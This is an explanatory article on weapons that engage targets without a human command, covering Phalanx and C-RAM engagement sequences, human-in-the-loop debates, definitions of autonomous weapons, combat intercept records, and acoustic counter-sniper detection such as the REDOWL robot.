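# Weapons that fire without a human command: close-in weapon systems, C-RAM and counter-sniper robots

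## What it means for a weapon to fire without a human command

Most weapons fire when a person pulls a trigger or presses a button. A smaller number can fire without a human command. Their sensors detect a target, a computer compares it with rules that people entered earlier, and the gun or launcher fires. The best known is the American Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that entered service at the end of the 1970s as a warship's last defence against missiles. Bases on land use a version of it, C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar), against rockets and shells. Weapons like the Phalanx are called close-in weapon systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that more than 45 states operate about 2,000 of them.

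Automatic engagement means that a weapon selects a target and fires at it without a human command for that shot. People design the weapon, decide where to put it, enter its limits and switch it on, but nobody looks at the particular target and orders the weapon to fire.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. One common list, which the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use, runs: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In an air defence system the same chain looks roughly like this:

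1. **Detect.** A radar picks up an object.
2. **Track.** The system follows the object and calculates its speed and path.
3. **Identify.** The system checks whether the object is inside a zone where it may fire. People draw up these zones from the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also run an electronic friend-or-foe check.
4. **Select.** If several threats arrive together, a computer ranks them by criteria that people programmed in advance.
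5. **Fire.** The gun or launcher shoots.
6. **Check the result.** The system or its crew assesses whether the shot worked.

A machine can perform all of these steps, and Bode and Watts describe air defence computers that run the whole targeting process once a crew has switched them on. Many weapons automate only some of the steps, and Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, give two examples. The Samsung SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, finds its targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. A precision-guided bomb or missile moves and triggers by itself, but a person chooses its target. Neither meets the definition of automatic engagement, because a human either selects the target or fires the weapon.

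Automating the early steps can still affect the later ones. Lundgren and Wood are much less troubled by a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than by one that finds the target and then presents it to a person. In the second case, the person's decision starts from the machine's identification of the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from the American air force officer John Boyd, who described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the engagement. With a human *on* the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene.

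An air defence battery can illustrate the first two. In manual mode, its operator authorises each launch and is in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery detects targets and fires by itself within its programmed limits, while the operator is on the loop, watching and able to abort. So the terms can apply to a machine's setting as well as to the machine itself. A landmine is an old and simple example of the third, because no one decides when it goes off once a soldier has laid it and left.

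The shorthand is imprecise in borderline cases. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out that "in the loop" could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for its mission. Bode and Watts are inconsistent about an operator who only approves the machine's choice, as one of their charts puts that person on the loop and another puts them in it. Under Firlej and Taeihagh's rule, which is easier to apply, the human is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire without a human command, however little thought goes into the command.

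The roboticist Noel Sharkey wanted to capture how much thought a person gives to a command to fire. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines and judged each level.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | In |
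| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program offers | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | In |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable | In |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's target | Unacceptable | On |
| 5 | Takes no part; the program selects and attacks | Unacceptable | Out |

Sharkey judges level 3 more strictly than one might expect, given that a person still approves every attack. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests and not look for evidence against it. He relies partly on an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate. The experiment is decent evidence about choosing targets for cruise missiles, but it is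 less clear how far it applies to a gun crew facing a mortar shell, where there may be little contrary evidence to look for.

If an operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the weapon holds its fire at level 3 but attacks at level 4. Sharkey argues that the level 4 default undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. He also argues that a short deadline pushes people into fast, automatic thinking, which settles on one reading of a scene and suppresses doubt. In his example, an operator in a hurry sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a hostile gunman, when a look around might reveal that the man is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

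In practice the two levels can merge. Bode and Watts find that when an air defence system works at machine speed, the approval that level 3 requires becomes in effect a veto with a time limit. The operator must still formally approve, but someone who has only a few seconds to decide, and whose machine is usually right, is likely to approve out of habit, so the only real choice left is whether to object in time.

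The wording of the scale can hide how little time an operator has. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) restate level 4 as supervision by a human who keeps the power to override the weapon and abort the attack. This version omits the time limit, so a weapon whose operator has half a second to intervene is at the same level as one whose operator has ten minutes. Firlej and Taeihagh raise the same difficulty with two imaginary weapons, one that nobody can override after launch and one that an operator can override, but only within a very short time. They ask whether a human controls the second weapon at all, and say that engineering alone cannot answer that.

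### Limits set beforehand and decisions about each shot

People can also control a weapon by restricting in advance what it is able to do, which the loop vocabulary mostly leaves out. Firlej and Taeihagh call this control by design and contrast it with the "finger on the button", meaning control while the weapon is in action. Control by design includes testing and legal review. Commanders can add limits for a particular operation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, lists such limits on the types of target, the length of time, the area, and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself.

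Some authors think that human judgement belongs in the decision about when and how to use a weapon. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the law of war requires a weapon's effects to be lawful but doesn't require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians, and that people can secure lawful effects by making this decision with knowledge of the weapon's abilities. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compare this to how many armies treat their own troops, where a commander states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and leaves the execution to subordinates. Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats making a related point at the UN talks, that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

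That last point seems right, and it means that a well-limited automatic weapon could in some settings reflect more human judgement than a badly supervised manual one. But limits set beforehand apply to kinds of things, and someone has to be confident that everything of that kind will still be a proper target when the weapon fires. A mortar shell's status does not change in flight, but a vehicle's can change during use. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, goes back to ordinary use, and is then struck. A limit that allowed attacks on the bus was sound while it carried soldiers but wrong by the time of the strike.

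The difference between choosing targets and choosing a class of targets also affects which weapons a treaty would cover. The 2025 draft stated that an operator setting the parameters of a weapon's targets is not enough to take it out of the category. In September 2026 the chair of the expert group went further, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair distinguished a group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that selects targets from a class stays in the category. This appears to include a ship's gun instructed to shoot at anything that approaches fast enough.

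### Projectiles, crewed craft and people

Sharkey's scale does not account for what the weapon is shooting at, though much of the disagreement about automatic fire is about the target.

Incoming missiles, rockets and shells have nobody aboard, and neither do most drones. Lundgren and Wood note that weapons used against objects can often rely on very distinct markers of the object, and they consider the need for regulation less urgent when no human is inside. Some risk remains because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town.

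Sensors also detect crewed aircraft, boats and tanks as objects, but destroying them usually kills people. Lundgren and Wood accept that a weapon aimed only at objects may therefore be lethal by design. The ICRC groups tanks and warships with missiles as "military objectives by nature", meaning that their military character does not depend on how they are being used. Military targets are harder to distinguish in the air because air defences classify targets largely by speed and path. Bode and Watts examine several cases in which air defences brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft.

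Whether it is lawful to shoot a person can depend on what that person is doing at the moment. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a weapon would have to detect this. The ICRC doubts that weapons could fire automatically at people in realistic combat without a significant risk of breaking the law. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on whether such weapons are permissible, judge that machines are generally more reliable at identifying vehicles and other platforms than at assessing whether a person is a combatant.

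One gun may be able to fire at all of these kinds of target. Close-in weapon systems can engage small boats as well as missiles. Bode and Watts report that the Russian exporter of one such system, the AK-630M-2, also advertises it for use against "enemy manpower" on shore. The word "defensive" is therefore a poor guide to what a weapon can hit, though the advertisement does not show that the gun would select those people by itself.

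### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Writers call the same weapon automatic, automated or autonomous, and they disagree on the difference. Bode and Watts follow the roboticist Alan Winfield, for whom an automated machine follows a fixed sequence while an autonomous one, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, responds to sensor data. Firlej and Taeihagh report a different usage, in which "automatic" describes simple mechanical responses, "automated" describes more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" describes machines with some ability to learn. The Phalanx, which follows programmed rules to respond to radar data, would be autonomous under the first scheme and automated under the second.

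In their draft of November 2026, Lundgren and Wood divide official and scholarly definitions of autonomous weapons into two groups. The "standard" view, which the Pentagon's directive on such weapons shares with the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, counts any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. This includes missile interceptors and landmines, and Lundgren and Wood complain that, read literally, it even includes combat dogs. "Demanding" views add conditions. Britain's defence ministry for years reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon met that condition, so the ministry could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording.

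That example suggests that some of the confusion is deliberate. Bode and Watts observe that states choose definitions that suit their interests, and cite testimony that arms companies emphasize autonomy in their marketing but play it down before the UN. Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition is enough. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and propose a basic definition close to the standard one. Users would then specify, as needed, how much autonomy a weapon has, which steps it applies to, and whether the targets are people or objects.

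On 4 September 2026, governments in the expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, reached consensus on the basic elements of a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). The wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. The chair told delegates that a system's capability counts, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood object that the wording is still far too broad, because falling debris makes many weapons built only to hit objects "capable of" killing. On their reading, a gun that shoots down mortar shells could count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

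A definition only fixes which weapons a rule would apply to. On what the rule should be, there are three main views:

- Machines may fire by themselves at incoming missiles, shells and drones, but a person must order any shot at people.
- Machines may also fire by themselves at people, if senior officials have reviewed and approved the weapon.
- Machines must never select and fire at people, whoever approves it, and a treaty should prohibit weapons that do.

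## How Phalanx and C-RAM find, track and fire at a target

### From the *Eilat* to the bases in Iraq

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Until then, as Watts and Bode explain in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021), designers had built air defences mainly to stop fighter aircraft. An anti-ship missile is much smaller than an aircraft and can fly so low that a ship's radar detects it late. The US Navy wanted a gun to shoot down missiles that got past a fleet's other defences. Engineers proposed the Phalanx in 1968, production began in 1978, and the Navy deployed it on the aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea* in 1980.

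Radar-directed guns predate the Phalanx. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented during the Second World War. The survey finds that radars and computers have improved since then, but the operating principle has stayed the same. The Phalanx's designers, though, made it self-contained by putting a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a gun on one mount, which could work without the ship's other sensors. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) described the original version as "completely autonomous". The Navy later linked many of the guns to its ships' combat systems.

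The land version of Phalanx began with an urgent request in June 2004 from the American-led command in Iraq for protection against mortars and rockets. A warning system reached Iraq in February 2005 and the first gun in May, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal year 2006. The Army could move that fast because it used the naval gun almost unchanged. A programme manager at Raytheon, the manufacturer, said the land and naval versions shared 99.9 percent of their gun-mount hardware (Martin, 2007, *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*).

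### One engagement at sea

Martin divides an engagement into six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment.

The search radar sweeps the area around the ship. For each object it finds, it supplies the computer with a bearing, distance, speed, heading and height. The computer then has to separate threats from everything else in the air. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx computer does this with a series of tests of the object's path and speed:

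1. Is the object getting closer? The computer discards anything moving away.
2. Could it hit the ship? If the object is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its speed and heading whether it could still turn and strike.
3. Is its speed between a minimum and a maximum? The crew can adjust both limits within the range that the system allows.

None of these tests identifies the object. The mount reportedly has no friend-or-foe interrogator of its own, and Martin's plan of a land site shows one only as an option. A friendly aircraft approaching at a speed within the limits set by the crew could therefore pass all three tests. The risk to it depends largely on what those limits are and on whether anyone has put the gun in automatic mode while friendly aircraft are nearby.

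Once an object passes, the mount turns to face it and the tracking radar takes over at roughly 8 kilometres. This radar covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures position far more precisely. That precision is necessary because the computer has to aim where the target will be when the rounds arrive. The rounds leave the barrels at about 1.1 kilometres per second. Even without slowing down, they would need 1.4 seconds to cover 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying a little below the speed of sound travels some 400 metres in that time.

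Manual and automatic mode differ only at the fourth step. When the computer calculates that a burst has a good enough chance of hitting, it recommends firing. In manual mode the gun fires only if an operator acts on the recommendation, while in automatic mode it opens fire without an operator, typically at about 2 kilometres.

The Phalanx gun has six rotating barrels and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. As it fires, it uses the results of earlier shots to correct its aim, a method called closed-loop spotting. The tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds, the computer measures the angle by which the rounds miss, and the mount shifts to reduce that angle.

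The correction comes after a delay, and the gun fires about a hundred more rounds on the old aim before the first ones have flown 1.5 kilometres. Martin's diagram shows this delay. The first possible intercept is followed by a measured miss, then the first corrected round, then continuous correction until the gun stops. The National Research Council explains that the designers also made the gun scatter its rounds slightly to compensate for pointing errors.

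In the last step, the computer checks whether the target is still a threat. If it isn't, the gun stops and the radar goes back to searching. This check can fail. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx fired again at a drone that was already falling, and its rounds killed an officer on another American ship.

The National Research Council judged the Phalanx ineffective beyond a few kilometres and inside about 500 metres. At very short range, the gun has to detonate the missile's warhead, presumably because a missile that is only damaged would still hit the ship. The council also found limited capability against missiles that manoeuvre, though this may be out of date because the Navy has since fitted better radars, barrels and ammunition. The short range and small magazine, however, come with using a 20-millimetre gun. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives a capacity of 1,550 rounds, which is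 21 seconds of firing at the full rate.

Block 1B, a version from 1999, added an infrared camera and control stations so that the gun could engage small craft and slow aircraft. Operators can use these stations to track and identify a target by eye before engaging it, according to *Last line of defense*, a product page from RTX, Raytheon's parent company. The National Research Council lists the camera with the words "man-in-the-loop". It seems that a person normally looks at a boat before the gun fires at it, whereas against a missile the gun can run the whole sequence alone. Martin's list of objects on which the company had tried the system includes jet skis, helicopters and a swimmer, though a "track only" label on the slide suggests that the gun followed some of them without firing.

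### What C-RAM changes

A base in Baghdad has neighbours and helicopters coming and going all day, whereas a warship usually has empty water around it. The incoming shells are also small, and many of them will miss even if they aren't intercepted. The Army therefore kept the gun and changed most of the system around it.

The land version uses other radars in addition to the gun's own. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes a small counter-mortar radar that covers every direction out to about 7.5 kilometres, an air defence radar called Sentinel and, where a base has them, the larger radars that artillery units use to locate enemy guns. A control system combines their data into a single track and passes it to the gun.

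The central calculation is also different, because a ship's Phalanx checks whether an object could hit the ship, while the land gun checks whether a shell will land in an area that people have marked out in advance. An unguided shell follows a predictable curve, so a computer can use a few radar readings to work out where it will land and where it came from. The gun's radar passes an object to the tracking stage only if this prediction shows a threat to the protected area.

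The system also uses the predicted landing point to set off alarms. Sirens and lights warn only the people in the danger zone, unless the base commander wants the whole base warned. The alarms work without a gun. When the Pentagon's test office wrote its 2006 assessment, seven bases in Iraq had the warning system and only one of them had guns.

Phalanx units can often locate an enemy mortar sooner than other sources can, according to the Army. The base commander then decides on what the test office called "the best lethal or non-lethal response". The same radar track may lead to automatic fire at the shell and to a human decision about whether to attack the people who launched it.

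Rounds that miss their target fall back to the surface. Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges*, on British guns in Basra, describes ammunition as a major difference between the naval and land versions. Ships fire solid tungsten penetrators, and Martin warned that the standard naval round could be lethal around a base. The land gun fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves after roughly 2.3 kilometres if they hit nothing. Martin claims on one slide that this ammunition "eliminates" collateral damage, but on a later slide only that it "reduces" it. The later claim is more plausible because fragments of the rounds and the intercepted shell still fall on whatever is below.

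Crews can program sectors in which the gun will not fire, to protect aircraft, and change them as air traffic changes. Martin recommends at least two guns per site. Together they cover all 360 degrees, and if they are placed correctly, both can engage the same attack.

SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the land gun could engage only incoming projectiles, while the naval one could also fire at boats, mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land. This looks more like a rule about use than a limit of the machine, since Martin was already offering the land version against cruise missiles, slow aircraft and surface targets in 2007. Drones are now among its regular targets. In August 2025 an American air defence brigade held its first live-fire exercise with the gun at Fort Bliss, Texas, in over a decade, and CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Video Gallery* describes such training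 as preparation against both shells and drones.

### Who gives the order to fire

Published accounts disagree about this, partly because some describe what the gun can do and others what its crews do.

Martin lists three ways of operating both versions: "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated". He doesn't define the third, but it probably means that the gun works as part of a ship's or base's wider control system. He says the land version can detect, track and engage anything in flight that could hit the defended area, without any outside cue. Defense Industry Daily likewise writes that the Phalanx fires "either autonomously or under manual command". There is no reason to doubt that the automatic mode exists, but a sales presentation and a trade publication are weak evidence of how often soldiers select it.

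The Army's field manual is ambiguous about whether a person must approve each engagement. It says the gun's radar provides "autonomous target detection and engagement", but it also describes a control system that sends the gun "engagement commands". A person might release each of those commands, or software might send them. Elsewhere the Army says the platoon leader asks the base commander for authorisation to engage. That passage is mostly about identifying the source of an attack and clearing return fire, so it may not apply to shooting down shells.

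The most specific account is *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (2009) by Brabenec, an Army journalist who watched soldiers at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, prepare sailors to run the guns in Iraq. Brabenec reports that soldiers in an engagement operations cell monitored the airspace and approved firing. Sailors at the guns waited for that approval and made a last check that the target was not a coalition aircraft. The gun then fired only at mortar shells or rockets inside the threat zone.

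This article deserves more weight than a list of modes because almost all of the instructors had served with the gun in combat, and they were teaching the sailors the job they were about to do. It is still a single article, 17 years old, about a training course on a range with tighter safety limits than a base in Iraq would have had.

"Approval" could still mean either consent to each target or a general release for the length of an attack. The sailors' final look at the intended target suggests the first. If so, C-RAM in Iraq had a human in the loop and did not engage targets automatically, even though it could have. That would put it at level 3 on Sharkey's scale, where a person approves a target that a program has selected. The operators could help by knowing whether friendly aircraft were nearby, and Brabenec says this is what they checked.

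Navies evidently use both the automatic and manual modes. Watts and Bode report that the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when it malfunctioned during a missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War, while a Japanese destroyer's gun was under manual control when it shot down an American aircraft by mistake in 1996. Kunstmann (2025), in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes the purpose of such weapons as responding automatically and faster than a person could, which suggests that crews expecting a missile attack would favour the automatic mode. Watts and Bode caution that the rules of engagement are uncertain, and those rules would be better evidence of when crews use each mode than any technical description.

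News reports of interceptions in Baghdad in 2026 show that the guns fired, but not whether a soldier approved each target, so they aren't evidence of automatic engagement.

### How often the guns hit

The evidence from Iraq is favourable but limited. The Pentagon's test office found the warning and interception functions "very effective in reducing casualties" but gave no interception rate. Only one of the seven bases had guns, so the alarms probably accounted for much of the reduction. The office also noted that units were using improvised procedures. The Army had reportedly counted its hundredth intercepted mortar bomb in Iraq by the middle of 2008, but calculating a rate would also require the number of shells the guns tried to stop. Some sources give a figure of 70 percent for Afghanistan, usually without the underlying counts.

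In 2020 Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three of the land systems after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed, according to Defense Industry Daily. Taiwan also wanted to cover whole airfields, and the gun protects only a small area. The lack of data appears to conflict with the test office's praise in 2006 for the Army's "effective rapid testing", but the Army may have run quick trials to get the gun to Iraq and never followed them with a full evaluation.

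The clearest numbers come from Kabul, where attackers fired five rockets at the airport on 30 August 2021, as American forces were finishing their withdrawal. Pentagon officials, quoted by Defense Daily, said that C-RAM had shot down one, that three had landed outside the airfield, and that one had landed inside without effect. The system is supposed to let rockets go if they will miss the protected area, and the three that fell outside may well have been in that group. The computer may also have predicted that the one that landed inside would hit somewhere harmless, or the gun may have fired and missed. The success rate is 20 percent if all five rockets count as attempts, 50 percent if the three that fell outside are excluded, and 100 percent if the one that landed inside is excluded too.

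The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put the guns back in the news. American units had kept them in the region, and *Land Phalanx Weapon System Crew Optimizes Defense Capabilities* (Boyington, 2025) shows a crew calibrating one in July 2025. On 7 March 2026, militias fired Katyusha rockets at the US embassy in Baghdad. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), a senior Iraqi security official told Reuters that C-RAM had shot down one rocket and that none had landed inside the embassy. *Rocket Attack Intercepted Over US Embassy In Baghdad* (2026), an AFP article carried by Channels TV, reports that "air defence systems" intercepted "rockets", in the plural.

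A heavier attack followed on 17 March. Nazeh and Rasheed's *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* (2026) reports that a Reuters witness saw at least three drones flying towards the embassy. C-RAM shot down two, and the third struck the compound. The size of the attack is uncertain, because security sources told Reuters of rockets and at least five drones, while an official quoted in AFP's *Drone, rocket attack targets US embassy in Baghdad* (2026) counted three drones and four rockets.

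A week earlier, six drones had flown at an American diplomatic support centre near Baghdad airport, and defenders shot down five. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, quotes that count from a Washington Post report, but the quoted passage contains no statement that C-RAM shot them down.

| Attack | Launched | Shot down | Hit inside the site | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul airport, 30 August 2021 | 5 rockets | 1 | 1, no effect | Pentagon officials |
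| US embassy, Baghdad, 7 March 2026 | Rockets, number uncertain | 1 | None | An Iraqi security official |
| Diplomatic support centre, Baghdad, 10 March 2026 | 6 drones | 5, weapon not specified | 1 | Washington Post |
| US embassy, Baghdad, 17 March 2026 | At least 3 drones, plus rockets | 2 drones | At least 1 drone | A Reuters witness and officials |

These cases are too few and too different to average. Witnesses on the street could also mistake a miss for an interception, because self-destructing rounds burst in the air whether or not they hit anything. It is safer to conclude that the gun can hit rockets, shells and drones in combat, but that even a small attack can get something past it. Mahmoud (2026), in *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad*, reported another drone interception near the fortified government district on 27 October.

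Ships' totals from the same war are larger but are weak evidence about the Phalanx, because destroyers carry longer-range missiles to shoot down missiles and drones, and a Phalanx fires only at what gets past them. The destroyer USS *Spruance* destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment (Bahtic (2026), *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). Its sister ship USS *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones (Hlad (2026), *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). In one well-documented case, the Phalanx on USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi missile in January 2024 (Ziezulewicz (2024), *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*).

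### Other systems in service

SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. That count covers long-range missile batteries as well as close-in guns, and goes back to a Soviet system from 1957. Watts and Bode's narrower catalogue lists 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. The lower estimate given earlier covered only close-in systems.

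Defense Industry Daily reports that more than 895 Phalanx systems had been built for 22 navies by February 2007, whereas Watts and Bode give 850 for 24 states by 2017. These can't both be correct running totals, but the order of magnitude is clear. The land version is much rarer, and *Weapon Systems 2011*, a US Army handbook, lists only Australia and the United Kingdom as foreign customers.

The table gives the main alternatives. Most of its details come from Watts and Bode, who relied heavily on manufacturers' descriptions. Its lists of users are from 2021 or earlier.

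| System | What it fires at | Mode | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands), ship's gun | Anti-ship missiles, aircraft, fast boats | Automatic from detection to destruction; manual tracking of boats after an upgrade | Netherlands, Belgium, Chile, Portugal, Qatar, South Korea, UAE; Britain until 2015 |
| AK-630M (Russia), ship's gun | Missiles, aircraft, small boats, mines, targets on shore | Automatic, or directed by an operator | Russia, China, Croatia, India, Vietnam |
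| Kashtan-M (Russia), ship's guns and missiles | Missiles and other air threats, small sea and ground targets | Automatic from target acquisition to engagement | Russia, China, India |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia), guns and missiles on a vehicle | Aircraft, cruise missiles, guided bombs, drones | Has an automatic mode | Russia and 12 other states |
| MANTIS (Germany), guns at a base | Rockets, shells, drones, aircraft, cruise missiles | Automatic once a crew activates it; the crew can shut it down | Germany |
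| Rolling Airframe Missile and SeaRAM (United States), ship's missiles | Mainly anti-ship missiles | The missile homes by itself after launch; SeaRAM can operate autonomously or through the ship's combat system | United States and others |
| Active protection systems on tanks and other vehicles | Incoming anti-tank rockets and missiles | Can detect, select and attack without human involvement | Several armies, including Israel's |

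Unlike a gun's rounds, the Rolling Airframe Missile steers itself toward an incoming missile. It first follows the radio signals from that missile's radar, then switches to following its heat. SeaRAM combines a launcher for Rolling Airframe Missiles with the Phalanx's sensors, which gives a ship a longer reach than the Phalanx gun does.

Active protection systems use the same idea to defend a single vehicle. Sensors on a tank detect an approaching rocket, and a launcher fires at it just before impact. SIPRI's data set contains 17 active protection systems, 56 air defence systems and only three robotic sentry weapons, which are designed to watch for people.

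The German MANTIS and the American C-RAM do nearly the same job, shooting down threats such as mortar shells, but their crews have different roles. The MANTIS crew assesses the situation in the air and decides whether to activate the system. Once activated, MANTIS fires without further human involvement unless someone orders a rapid shutdown because of a targeting error or a change in the situation. At Fort Sill, the Americans were teaching C-RAM crews to approve the engagement itself. The usual terms are "on the loop" for the German crew and "in the loop" for the American one.

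Automation does not guarantee protection. Drones reportedly destroyed up to nine Pantsir-S1 systems in Libya in May 2020 alone. The designers have since worked on a version that is more effective against small, slow aircraft.

The exporter of the AK-630M advertises a variant for use against people on shore. A technical description that Watts and Bode quote calls the gun "completely automatic", but adds that operators can direct it from optical control posts if it is damaged or when they fire at targets on shore. So the gun can engage a missile automatically, but appears to rely on a human operator when the target is a person on land.

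## Counter-sniper robots and sentry guns: which ones fire and which only point

Most weapons built to find people on land leave a human to decide whether to shoot. The two main kinds are counter-sniper systems and sentry guns. Counter-sniper systems locate a shooter from the gunshot, and some then turn a camera or a gun toward the spot. Sentry guns watch a border or perimeter and can detect and follow anyone who enters.

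There is no public evidence that any army has fielded a counter-sniper robot authorized to fire by itself. At least one sentry gun, the South Korean Super aEgis II, can be set to fire at people without a human command, though its maker has said customers do not use it that way.

### How a gunshot gives away the shooter

A rifle shot usually makes two sounds. Hot gas bursting from the barrel causes the muzzle blast, which spreads in every direction at the speed of sound. It lasts 3 to 5 milliseconds and is loudest in the direction the barrel points, according to *Gunshot Airborne Surveillance with Rotary Wing UAV-Embedded Microphone Array*. A bullet flying faster than sound also trails a cone-shaped shock wave, a small sonic boom that lasts about 0.2 milliseconds. The bullet outruns the sound of the gun, so people near its path hear a "crack" from the shock wave and then a "thump" from the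 gun, according to The Register's *Steel Cloud servers to power US Navy robo-cannon kit* (2008).

The gap between the two sounds depends on the distance to the shooter. Suppose a bullet travels at 850 metres per second, 2.5 times the speed of sound, and passes close to a soldier 400 metres from the shooter. If the bullet did not slow down, the soldier would hear the crack after about 0.5 seconds and the thump after about 1.2. In general the gap is *d*(1/*c* − 1/*v*), where *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of sound and *v* the speed of the bullet. A computer that can estimate the bullet's speed can therefore calculate the range from the gap.

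The crack is a poor guide to the gun's direction because the shock wave carries information about the bullet's path but not about where it started. In the same example, a listener beside the path would hear the crack coming from about 66 degrees away from the gun. *Why Did the Earwitnesses to the John F. Kennedy Assassination Not Agree* uses this effect to explain the conflicting testimony from Dallas in 1963. An onlooker on one stretch of pavement would have heard the crack from the sky to the southeast, then the muzzle blast from the left. A detector has to separate the two sounds before it can use either. Many pistol bullets fly slower than sound and make no crack, so the detector has only the blast to work with.

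Light from a muzzle flash arrives almost at once, so the delay before the bang gives the distance to the shooter, as it does with lightning and thunder. Firefly, an American sensor described in the U.S. Army's *Army harnesses sun to reduce casualties from sniper attacks*, combines microphones with infrared detectors for this purpose. Infrared detectors need a clear view of the flash, whereas sound can bend around a wall.

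Sound that bends around buildings or bounces off them also makes a blast harder to locate, because the simplest method compares arrival times at several microphones and assumes the sound took a straight line to each. The usual remedy, according to *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), is to install more microphones than the calculation needs and assume that enough of them will pick up sound that travelled nearly straight. The paper analyses live-fire tests of ShotSpotter, a gunshot location system, in Pittsburgh. When six or more sensors contributed, the method located 96 percent of shots to within 15 metres.

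A vehicle or robot cannot use this remedy because all its microphones are in one place. Vanderbilt University's *Countersniper System* identifies the need for a line of sight as the main limit on such stand-alone detectors. Several people shooting at once are even harder to locate, because the computer has to match each crack and thump to the right gun. Vanderbilt's engineers instead spread networked sensors over an area, and in a 2004 demonstration at Fort Benning their system located four people who fired almost simultaneously. A later version, fitted into soldiers' helmets, could also identify the calibre and type of weapon (Vanderbilt University's *Sniper location system turns heads* (2009)).

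The technology is still improving. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (November 2026) reports average location errors below 6.5 metres over 25,000 square metres, an area of three or four football pitches, and below 15 metres at larger scales. The system scored 0.70 for recognising gunshots, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An error of six metres is small enough for pointing a camera, but a gun aimed with that error could hit a neighbour's window instead of the gunman's.

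Knowing exactly where a shot came from does not establish who fired it or why. The shooter might be a friendly soldier, a policeman or a shopkeeper defending a shop. The type of weapon is only a weak clue, since both government forces and insurgents in Iraq carried Kalashnikovs. The shooter may also have left the place that the microphones locate, whereas a radar tracking an incoming shell follows the target itself.

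### REDOWL, a robot that points

The best-known counter-sniper robot, REDOWL (Robot Enhanced Detection Outpost with Lasers), had no gun. It was a 2.5-kilogram sensor package for the PackBot, a small robot that one soldier can carry. PackBot's maker, iRobot, developed it with Boston University's Photonics Center and two other firms, mostly with money from the Army Research Laboratory. McHale (2005) reported in *iRobot and Photonics Center create sniper detection system for land robots* that a prototype they showed at an Army trade meeting in Washington turned at once toward a simulated gunshot.

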